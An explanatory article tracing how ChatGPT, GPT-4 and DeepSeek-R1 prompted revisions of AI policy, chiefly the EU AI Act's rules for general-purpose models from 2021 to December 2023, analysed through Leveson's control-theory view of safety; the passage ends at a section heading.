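# How ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 Made Governments Revise Their AI Policies

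## How a regulator's picture of AI goes out of date

Governments were writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before most people had knowingly used it. The European Commission proposed a general AI law for the European Union in April 2021, and the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The American company OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Few officials had planned for these products. Over the same years, officials in Brussels, Beijing, Washington and London rewrote drafts, issued new orders and withdrew some old ones. These revisions can be read as corrections of mistaken beliefs about AI, but lobbying, elections and drafts already in progress could also explain them.

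### Models, compute and chips

All three products are based on language models. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. The finished model can answer questions, translate or write code, because each of these tasks amounts to continuing a text well. ChatGPT let people use such a model through a free chat window. GPT-4 was a stronger model that could also take images as input. DeepSeek trained R1 to work through a problem in writing before answering. It also published the weights, making R1 an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

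Most earlier AI products did one job, such as ranking job applications or flagging suspicious X-rays. A general-purpose AI model ("foundation model" is a nearly equivalent term) can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. When a developer releases one, nobody knows everything people will use it for, which is awkward for a regulator whose rules depend on the use.

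Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. Developers have generally found that more compute, together with more data, produces a more capable model. Officials therefore came to use compute as a rough proxy for ability that they could calculate before anyone had tested the model.

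The chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Very few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced chips, so a government that can restrict their sale has some control over who can train large models. US officials have changed their minds more than once about how much control such restrictions give.

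### Safety as a problem of control

The idea of a regulator with an outdated picture comes from safety engineering, and mostly from Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, treated safety as a problem of control, whereas engineers had traditionally explained accidents as chains of broken parts. In her account, an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their handbook for practitioners. No part of the spacecraft had broken, but the sensors on its legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The signals met the software's test for having landed, so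 the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

In this theory, a controller is a person, organisation or machine that tries to keep something, called the controlled process, within limits. Control actions are what the controller does to the process, and feedback is the information that comes back about the process's state. The process model is the controller's picture of the process, on which it bases its actions. For a human controller, it is a set of beliefs. A thermostat's process model may hold little more than the current and target temperatures. When the current temperature is below the target, the thermostat switches on the heating, and sensor readings update the stored temperature until the two match. Air traffic controllers need a much larger model, but it has the same kinds of content: how the variables should relate, what state they are in now, and how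 that state can change.

That last item matters most for AI policy. An official can know which AI products are on the market today and still have a poor mental model, because it leaves out how the market could change.

### A government as controller

Leveson intended the scheme to cover much more than machines. In her diagram of a typical regulated industry in the United States, Congress and the state legislatures sit at the top, with regulatory agencies beneath them and companies beneath those. Legislation passes down through these levels, while government reports, hearings, lobbying and news of accidents pass up. Lobbying counts as feedback because companies that lobby tell legislators something about the industry as well as what they want. *Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that borrows the title of Leveson's book, applies the scheme to AI. The essay, by a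 writer who modelled AI risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats a government department as a controller and notes that lobbying or a lack of staff could impair an AI regulator's understanding even where its information is good.

For AI, the controller is a government or one of its agencies, and the controlled process is the building, selling and use of AI. Control actions include laws, licence requirements and reporting duties, and feedback includes company filings, test results, hearings and the news. The process model is whatever officials believe about AI when they act.

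Suppose a ministry drafts an AI law in 2021. Its officials believe that every AI product has one purpose, which the seller knows. They list the risky purposes, among them hiring, require sellers of those products to test them, and have each seller file a form declaring what its product is for. A company then releases a general chatbot. Nobody sells it for hiring, but managers start pasting job applications into it and asking for a ranking. Leveson distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the ministry could commit any of them:

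- It does not act when it should. The duty to test never reaches the chatbot's developer, who declared no listed purpose.
- It acts where acting does harm. The alarmed ministry puts the full set of duties on every general-purpose model, and a university group stops publishing small models for research. Leveson and Thomas also count here an action of the right kind in the wrong amount, like braking too weakly; a legal threshold set too high or too low would be a case of it.
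- It acts too early, too late or out of order. An amendment takes three years to pass, or the ministry demands test results before anyone has devised a usable test.
- It stops too soon or carries on too long. The ministry suspends the duty after a quiet year, or goes on collecting forms about a kind of product that has left the market.

Leveson and Thomas call this list "provably complete". The last item applies only to actions that have a duration, as most laws do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to examine how people might lose control of AI systems. It describes the quiet-year mistake, in which regulators relax a rule because no accident has happened, even though that may have been luck. A ministry can also do the right thing and have companies ignore it. That failure is outside the list,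 and it is a problem of enforcement that better beliefs would not fix.

### How the beliefs go wrong

A process model can be wrong from the start, as the ministry's would be if general-purpose models were already on sale in 2021 and its officials had not looked. Probably more often, the model is outdated, meaning that it was about right when officials formed it and nobody corrected it as the technology changed. Leveson's example is the heart pacemaker. Engineers analysed its hazards on the assumption that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, whom the analysis did not cover.

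Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* explained in April 2026 that the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, came about in much the same way. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that tests had once shown not to react with the catalyst inside. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. Designers and operators thought a runaway reaction was impossible, although the new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. The Dutch regulators, who were also controllers here, were short of resources. At annual inspections they checked that the company had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. These inspections were unlikely to reveal a change in the catalyst's chemistry.

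Part of the trouble at Moerdijk was what the inspectors measured. Leveson writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators received a signal that a valve had moved as commanded, but the wiring could show only that power had reached it. The imaginary ministry's forms have the same defect because they record the purpose a seller declares, so collecting more of them would not reveal what managers were doing with a chatbot. Real governments had a similar problem. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argued that governments lacked insight into what models could do and had to rely on whatever developers chose to tell them. The paper advocated a national register of models, so it had reason to stress the gap, but it appeared almost two years after ChatGPT.

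Feedback can also come late. Leveson observes that standards may take years to write or change, long enough to fall behind the technology they cover. A common remedy is to give responsibility to people nearer the process, who learn of changes sooner. In AI those people are the developers, so regulators again depend on what developers volunteer.

Finally, officials can receive accurate information and misread or ignore it. A minister who watches a chatbot invent a court case may dismiss the technology, while one who watches it pass an exam may conclude that it can do a lawyer's job. Barrett and colleagues treat underestimating and overestimating an AI system as separate errors. Underestimating a system leaves in place safeguards designed for a weaker one, and overestimating it leads people to rely on it for work it cannot do. A surprising release can lead officials to switch from one error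 to the other.

### Reading officials' beliefs from their rules

Ministers and legislators spoke of risks, rights, competitiveness and national security rather than control loops. The control loop is an analyst's model of what they did. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst." *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a model depends on who draws it. For the study, eight people from a Dutch municipality's staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations helped map the governance of software that caseworkers use to decide who may receive welfare benefits. Their contributions revealed hazards missing from the city's public register of algorithms, including people being unable to contest a wrong decision. De Troya and colleagues regard the choice of what goes into such a map as political.

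The tool is harder to apply to national governments. A government has a different process model in each ministry and parliamentary committee, whereas a thermostat has only one. Those beliefs can't be measured directly, so they have to be inferred from definitions in draft laws, impact assessments, speeches and later admissions, and the wording of a law may record a compromise that none of its drafters fully believed in. People also disagree about what AI policy should prevent, whereas the loss at Moerdijk was plain to everyone. Leveson and Thomas let a system's stakeholders decide which losses count, so a fair standard for a rule is the purpose its makers stated. Barrett and colleagues left the regulatory layers out of their detailed analysis, and the case for treating an AI regulator as a controller rests more on analogy with other industries than on worked studies of AI law.

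### What a release can overturn

A capability surprise is a public AI release that contradicts what officials had assumed. Like an accident, it gives them feedback that no one had to request, and it may correct three different beliefs.

Some of a regulator's beliefs about AI concern ability, meaning what the best models can do. GPT-4 changed these most clearly, since it performed well on professional exams that earlier models had failed. Other beliefs concern how fast the public takes up a technology, and ChatGPT did the most to make these out of date. The technique behind it was not new, and OpenAI had offered developers access to a related model since 2020, but few officials had foreseen that millions of ordinary people would be using a general model within weeks. A third kind of belief concerns who can build advanced models and at what cost. DeepSeek-R1 unsettled these beliefs because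 a Chinese company had trained it while the United States was restricting China's supply of chips. Each release affected more than one kind of belief. Many people who tried ChatGPT, for example, had never used a language model before and were as surprised by its ability as by its popularity.

The distinction matters because each mistake calls for a different correction. Officials who underrated ability need ways of testing models. Those who misjudged adoption may find that their data protection or consumer law suddenly has to cover many more cases, even if the models improve no further. A mistake about builders and costs is a bigger problem for the rules themselves, since a duty that fits five large American companies may miss the sixth developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper from the summer after GPT-4, drew part of this distinction. It separated the problem of unexpected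 capabilities from that of proliferation, in which a dangerous capability quickly reaches people beyond any regulator's reach. It also pointed out that many existing and proposed rules dealt with the setting in which people use AI, as the imaginary ministry does.

### Releases and policy steps, 2021 to 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 7 October 2022 | United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
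| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March 2023 | UK government publishes its AI white paper |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act |
| 13 July 2023 | China publishes its Interim Measures for generative AI services |
| 17 October 2023 | United States tightens its chip export controls |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
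| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 13 January 2025 | United States announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
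| 13 May 2025 | United States announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |

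## The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT, April 2021 to June 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, started work on AI rules long before the public took an interest in language models. In mid-2018 it gathered 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers in Brussels, and a year later they published 33 recommendations. In 2020, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* (2023), European policymakers chose to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, because they reasoned that AI was neither good nor bad and that any danger depended on its use.

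The proposal of 21 April 2021 based its classification of AI systems on this belief. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It listed others, including hiring, school admissions and law enforcement, as high-risk, and made companies selling AI for these uses meet safety requirements before putting it on the market. For chatbots and "deepfakes" (realistic fake images, audio or video), it required only that people be told they were dealing with AI. Almost everything else was free of new duties. As the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc explains, a system's category depended on the purpose intended by its provider, the company putting it on the market.

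This described the AI products of the time reasonably well. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of digital policy, called the proposal "future-proof". It would let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list as they appeared, but would give it no comparable way to deal with a product that had no specific intended use.

### A system with no purpose to declare

The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, used image recognition to illustrate the difficulty. A system that can both identify signs of skin cancer and find potholes in photographs of roads has two very different intended purposes, and a general-purpose system may have many more.

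The Commission had difficulty assigning language models to a risk category because the same model can write a birthday message and rank job applicants. Classifying a model by its declared purpose would let it escape the high-risk rules, while classifying it by its most dangerous use would make nearly every general-purpose model high-risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) gives the same explanation, that a system not limited to one purpose has no specific use that would place it in a risk category.

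The Commission's proposal covered products like ChatGPT, but only as chatbots that might deceive people about whether they were talking to a machine. It did not address the model behind the chatbot, which another company could build into a hiring tool.

### Warnings in 2021

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the Commission, told Deccan Herald that he had returned a draft with 20 pages of comments. He complained that nothing outside the list of high-risk applications would count.

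The Commission then opened the proposal to public consultation. The Future of Life Institute submitted its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August 2021. According to AI Digital Ethics Utrecht, a website with notes on the consultation, the institute pointed to GPT-3, the OpenAI model then available to developers, which often completed sentences about Muslims with words such as "bombs" and "murder". Any product built on the model would inherit that bias, so the institute wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses. On 10 August, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) at the University of Cambridge welcomed the proposal in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, but thought officials might have to adapt the way they identified high-risk systems over time.

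So the Commission received accurate feedback more than a year before ChatGPT. By then, however, the text was with the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the two institutions that amend EU laws. Ministers from the member states negotiate in the Council. Its presidency, which passes to a different country every six months, chairs the meetings and drafts the compromise texts.

### Slovenia leaves general-purpose AI out

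Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), went to the delegations on 30 November, exactly one year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text already mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, and described general-purpose systems as able to perform functions such as question answering and translation.

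A new Article 52a covered general-purpose systems. A recital (one of the numbered paragraphs explaining an EU law) stated that such a system should not count as having an intended purpose, so selling or using one would not by itself trigger any duty. The duties would fall on whoever put the system to a regulated use under their own name or built it into a regulated product. The original developer "should cooperate, as appropriate".

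This was consistent with the Commission's belief that risk comes from use, but it gave the work to the people least able to do it. A small recruitment firm building on an American company's language model would have had to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned that the exclusion could stifle innovation, and the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) repeated the warning.

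Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, counts Slovenia's Article 52a as the first step towards separate treatment of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape the later provisions. The digital rights group Open Future filed the same text under the title *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Both descriptions are fair, because Slovenia's officials had noticed the gap in the classification and chose to write it into their proposal.

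### France brings it back in

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed that choice. Its draft of 13 May, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022), deleted Article 52a and inserted Articles 4a to 4c.

Article 4b based the obligations for a general-purpose system on its possible uses rather than its intended purpose. If customers might use the system for something on the high-risk list, its developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, user instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity. France left out the requirements for human oversight and automatic logging, which depend more on where a system operates. Developers would check their own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give companies building on their systems the information they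 needed.

Article 4c exempted developers from these requirements if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the system's instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it was invalid if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A developer that detected or heard of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" also had to act. But the duty to monitor a product after its release was in Article 4b, so an exempt developer would not have had to look for misuse. Regulators would therefore have learned little from the exclusion about how people used the system.

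Small and medium-sized companies, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, were exempt. The drafters seem either to have assumed that any model worth worrying about would come from a large company, or to have accepted the risk to help European start-ups. Civil society groups also assumed that such models would come from large companies. In Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, dated 25 October 2022, ten organisations argued for duties on developers partly because there were "only a handful" of them, all with enormous resources.

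France's stated reasons concerned fairness between companies. In a progress report of 16 May 2022, the Council of the EU explained that the new articles would divide responsibilities fairly along the chain from the developer of a general-purpose system to the company that sells a high-risk product. The dispute was over who should bear the costs of compliance, and nothing in the Council's explanation suggests that officials feared what general-purpose models could do.

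### The Council's position of December 2022

The Council formally adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but governments had agreed on the text before the release. The Czech Republic, which followed France in the Council presidency, finished the text, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported on 15 November that the presidency had already sent out the final version. National ambassadors endorsed it on 18 November, a vote that Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* treated as the adoption itself. A week later, the Council circulated a statement in which Germany supported the text while asking for improvements.

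The bargain kept the French idea that general-purpose systems which might be put to high-risk uses should meet some high-risk requirements. It left the difficult question of how those requirements should apply for the Commission to decide later, in an implementing act (a detailed rule made under powers in the main law). Until then, developers would not have known what they had to do.

*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, links the delay to intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses deploying their systems. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in the autumn of 2022 governments had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. Both explanations could be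 true, since a company that wants to avoid a rule has reason to tell governments that it is premature.

### Parliament changes its mind about the model

Parliament was slower than the Council, so it was still drafting when ChatGPT appeared. Tudorache and his fellow rapporteur, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, had published a draft report in April 2022, and members had argued about general-purpose AI since that summer. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

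Tudorache's statements from these months are not fully consistent. Deccan Herald reports that, before ChatGPT's release, he already wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. But a law-journal article, *GDPR lessons for AI Regulatory Policymaking*, quotes him telling Reuters in early 2023 that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in any depth. In March, in Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*, he promised rules for general-purpose AI and "foundational models in particular". Perhaps he distinguished between regulating a general model and regulating the content it generates, or changed his mind about what Parliament would accept.

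That March, the rapporteurs wanted to add systems that produce complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. This was the obvious fix under the Commission's scheme, since it dealt with a new product by extending the list. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". A system used to write a birthday message would have fallen under the same rules as one used for hiring.

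Companies objected too. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings between members of Parliament and lobbyists on AI that March, more than in any other month of its 2023 data. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each registered four. Minutes of a meeting between Microsoft and the Commission that month show the company asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". This was also the Commission's principle from 2020, and it was harder to correct once outdated because some of those giving feedback benefited from it.

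Parliament dropped the high-risk listing in the following weeks, which the campaigners saw as a victory for lobbying. The timing is consistent with that, but a count of meetings can't show what persuaded anyone, and Voss's objection was a good one. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled Microsoft staff pressing for voluntary commitments in March, but Parliament adopted mandatory requirements.

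The European Parliament's political groups reached a provisional deal on 28 April 2023, which European Newsroom's *Regulating the unknown* described as centred on foundation models. Two committees agreed the text on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

In *Europe's first AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press report published in The Christian Science Monitor two days before the committee vote, Tudorache said lawmakers had considered general-purpose AI earlier but had been unsure how to cover it, or whether they needed to. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," he said, and for anyone still doubtful "the doubt was quickly vanished". He wanted the text passed, so he had reason to describe a sudden consensus. But he also said there had been doubters, which supports the view that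 ChatGPT settled a dispute already in progress.

### Article 28b

Parliament's solution was a separate article for foundation models, which it defined, broadly following a Stanford University paper, as models that developers train on broad data at scale, design for general output and can adapt to many distinct tasks. A foundation model would not be high-risk by default. Its provider would have duties anyway. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, and another firm's analysis, Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), set them out. The provider would have to:

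- show, through design, testing and analysis before and throughout development, that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to democracy and the rule of law, and to the environment, and document the risks that remained;
- use only data that it had put through suitable checks, including for bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and of "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the model;
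- apply standards for saving energy and limiting environmental harm;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for companies building on the model;
- run a quality management system to keep track of its compliance;
- register the model in an EU database before releasing it.

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to make clear to people that AI had produced the content, build in safeguards against output that broke EU law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Tudorache told the Associated Press that the summaries would help writers and artists seek redress.

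Article 28b dropped the French exemption, so a provider could no longer avoid its duties by ruling out hiring in its instructions. The article applied even if the model was free, open-source or part of another product. It also covered companies offering access to a model over the internet, so a developer and the firm building an application on its model could both be providers with duties of their own.

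Much of the article depended on words like "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable", which in June 2023 nobody could turn into a test. Parliament partly recognised this, and its adopted text (European Parliament, 2023) required a proposed AI Office to work with benchmarking authorities on ways to measure foundation models. The office would also hold regular talks with developers, issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", record known cases and report every year on the state of the technology. This was a real improvement in feedback over the first draft, which had relied on sellers to declare a purpose, but it still relied on developers to be forthcoming. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that developers rarely disclosed adequate information about data, computing or deployment.

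### Changes that predate ChatGPT

Parliament extended some provisions that officials had drafted long before November 2022 and added others that were in neither the earlier proposal nor the Council's drafts.

| Subject | Before ChatGPT | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | April 2021: chatbots and deepfakes | A further duty on providers of generative models |
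| A legal category for general systems | November 2021, to exempt them | A category for foundation models, to regulate them |
| Duties on the original developer | May 2022, if high-risk use is possible and not excluded | Duties whatever the use |
| Registration in an EU database | April 2021: some high-risk systems | Foundation models as well |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | None | New |
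| Official record of large training runs | None | New |

The third row contains the largest change. Up to December 2022, every draft that put duties on developers did so because a customer might use the system for something on the high-risk list. Article 28b attached the duties to the model itself. Surprise at ChatGPT may not be the only reason for the change, because Parliament's debate began in the summer of 2022 and Tudorache already favoured covering these models. But Slovenia's officials had seen what general-purpose systems could do, and France's had seen that the developer should share the work, and neither had proposed duties that applied regardless of use.

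Parliament and the Council therefore entered the trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Commission over the final text, with different positions. They did not agree on a common one until December 2023.

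## How the EU agreed rules for general-purpose models

The trilogue began in June 2023. Spain took over the Council presidency in July and negotiated for the 27 governments. It had to reconcile Parliament's duties on foundation models with the Council's duties on systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. In a Council of the EU note that November, the presidency suggested that both approaches came from "the same concerns and objectives". This understated the difference, because the Council's text let developers avoid its duties by ruling out high-risk uses and Parliament's did not.

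### Two tiers of models

By October the negotiators had an approach both sides could accept, with heavy duties for a few very capable models and light ones for the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes this as a retreat by Parliament from its plan for one set of rules covering every foundation model. The heavy duties would have applied mainly to leading developers outside Europe.

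The American companies had also changed their position. According to Wang's *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University based on drafts, position papers and minutes of lobbying meetings, most of the large companies stopped arguing about whether to regulate these models and started arguing about which ones to regulate. On 13 October Microsoft proposed using an amount of computation to separate ordinary foundation models from "advanced" ones. Google objected that nobody had a clear way to tell the tiers apart. On 17 October the Spanish presidency proposed a category of highly capable foundation models. The two sides seemed close to agreement at the trilogue meeting of 24 October, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023).

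The presidency circulated a legal text on 5 November. It would have required every developer to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in the EU's public database. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin, summarises the enforcement plan that the presidency added two days later. The Commission alone would have investigated and enforced certain duties, and it could have demanded access to a model instead of relying on what its developer declared. For "high-impact" models, it would have had to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful or forbidden.

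### The meeting of 10 November

In a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Negotiators met the next day to discuss those rules. Table.Media reported that Parliament's representatives left the meeting together because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when they walked out he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance". Five days later he put it at 50%. The next European elections were due in June 2024, and Tudorache considered the 6 December trilogue the last date for a deal.

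France had reversed its position. In 2022 it had itself proposed duties on developers, which at the time looked like duties on American companies. Mistral, a French developer of language models, was founded in April 2023 and raised more than €100 million within two months. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a somewhat older company. France and Germany now argued that the law would harm companies like these.

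France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which they circulated on 18 November. They repeated the Commission's belief from 2020 that the risk lies in applications of AI rather than in the technology, and they opposed "un-tested norms" and separate tiers. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document giving such facts as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of bias studies and security tests. The rest of the self-regulation would follow a code of conduct based on principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another's breaches to it.

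There would be no sanctions at first. Governments could introduce them only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The paper did not specify how long the observation period would last.

A law needs a qualified majority in the Council, which means 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of that population, so with one ally they could have blocked the entire Act. According to Table.Media, by 21 November there was no majority for binding rules on foundation models, but Parliament would not accept a law without them. In Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Benifei raised the option of leaving the matter to later implementing acts, as the Council had done in 2022. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he added.

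### The Commission's compromise

The Commission proposed its own text on 20 November. It kept the two tiers, adopted the three governments' proposals for codes and model cards, and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The presidency sent a version to the ambassadors on 28 November.

In that version, a model could enter the upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", in three ways. The law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations, and that it had significant reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The new AI Office, a body inside the Commission, could also designate a model. A developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria, and could argue that the model was an exception.

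Developers in both tiers could show that they complied by following a code of practice, and those that chose not to follow one would have to prove it in some other way. The three governments had proposed codes in their paper as a replacement for the law, but the agreement made them a way to comply with it.

The text kept changing until the last meeting. A leaked draft dated 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, cut the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, so that it covered more models. It also dropped the presumption about business users. Eight days earlier, the duty to evaluate models had applied to every developer. The new draft limited it to the upper tier and added adversarial testing and energy-use reporting for that tier. Developers who published their weights under an open licence were exempt from most of the duties, unless the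 model was in the upper tier.

Negotiators provisionally agreed the rules for general-purpose models in a first session of 22 hours, on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that they were still arguing on 8 December about police use of facial recognition and similar technology. They agreed on the whole Act late that night.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final text |
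|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | All foundation models, in one tier | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic-risk models |
| Documentation | Extensive technical documents; instructions for companies building on the model | A model card | Technical documents for the authorities; information for companies building on the model |
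| Training data | Checks on data, including for bias; summary of copyrighted data | Results of bias studies on the card | Copyright policy; summary of all training content |
| Risks | Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks, with independent experts | Results of security tests on the card | Systemic-risk models: evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Through the code | Systemic-risk models |
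| Serious incidents | No separate duty | None | Systemic-risk models: report to the authorities |
| Public register or notice | Register every model | None | Systemic-risk models: notify the Commission |
| Open-source models | Full duties | A model card | Copyright policy and training summary, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

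Most developers only had to disclose information. Parliament had wanted every developer to identify and reduce risks, but the agreed rules required this only of the upper tier. They also dropped Parliament's data checks and quality management system as separate duties. Parliament did win on the issue that had caused the walkout, because the duties were binding and carried fines.

### Who softened the duties

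Wang's thesis examined why the EU institutions resisted heavy lobbying until June 2023 and then gave way by December. Wang used process tracing, which follows a case step by step to identify causes. Wang divided the period from June 2022 to December 2023 into three phases and compared the drafts at the end of each on two disputed points: where general-purpose AI belonged in the risk scheme, and whether open-source and research models should be exempt. Wang then used congruence analysis to check the record against rival explanations.

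Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had the most money and lobbied hardest in the spring of 2023, but Parliament then adopted the strictest text of all. The rules became lighter only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had little lobbying experience, joined in. To explain this, Wang tested whether the two companies had better access to their own governments, argued differently, or gave technical information that officials found more believable.

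There is strong evidence that Aleph Alpha and Mistral had access to their national governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023, one of them with the chancellor, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August. Mistral's executives dined with President Macron. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had supported tighter regulation while in office, joined Mistral and campaigned against the rules for general-purpose models. Wang found little record of the large American companies lobbying national governments directly on the Act.

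The companies' arguments did not explain the difference. Small and large firms both met officials in private, complained in the press and warned that regulation would damage Europe's competitiveness. The small firms supplied less technical detail than Google or OpenAI, so if officials trusted them more, it was probably because they were European. Wang concedes that the evidence for this is indirect.

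The finding about access seems right, but it is harder to say whether access produced the lighter rules. National governments joined the negotiations in June 2023, after Parliament had written its own text, so some weakening of the rules was likely whoever lobbied the governments. Meetings with national ministers also leave fewer public records than meetings in Brussels, so a thin record of American lobbying in Paris or Berlin may not mean there was little of it.

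Parliament had accepted the two tiers, its largest concession, before the three governments revolted on 9 November. The compute threshold became stricter in the drafts between the revolt and the deal. The exemption for open-source models also appeared in those weeks, and Mistral, which publishes model weights, had lobbied members of Parliament on open source in October. But by Wang's own account, Google had asked for a similar exemption in June 2022. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, blamed the big companies for the whole deadlock. It was probably easier for France and Germany to adopt the big companies' arguments because small European firms were making them too.

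### What ChatGPT did to the law

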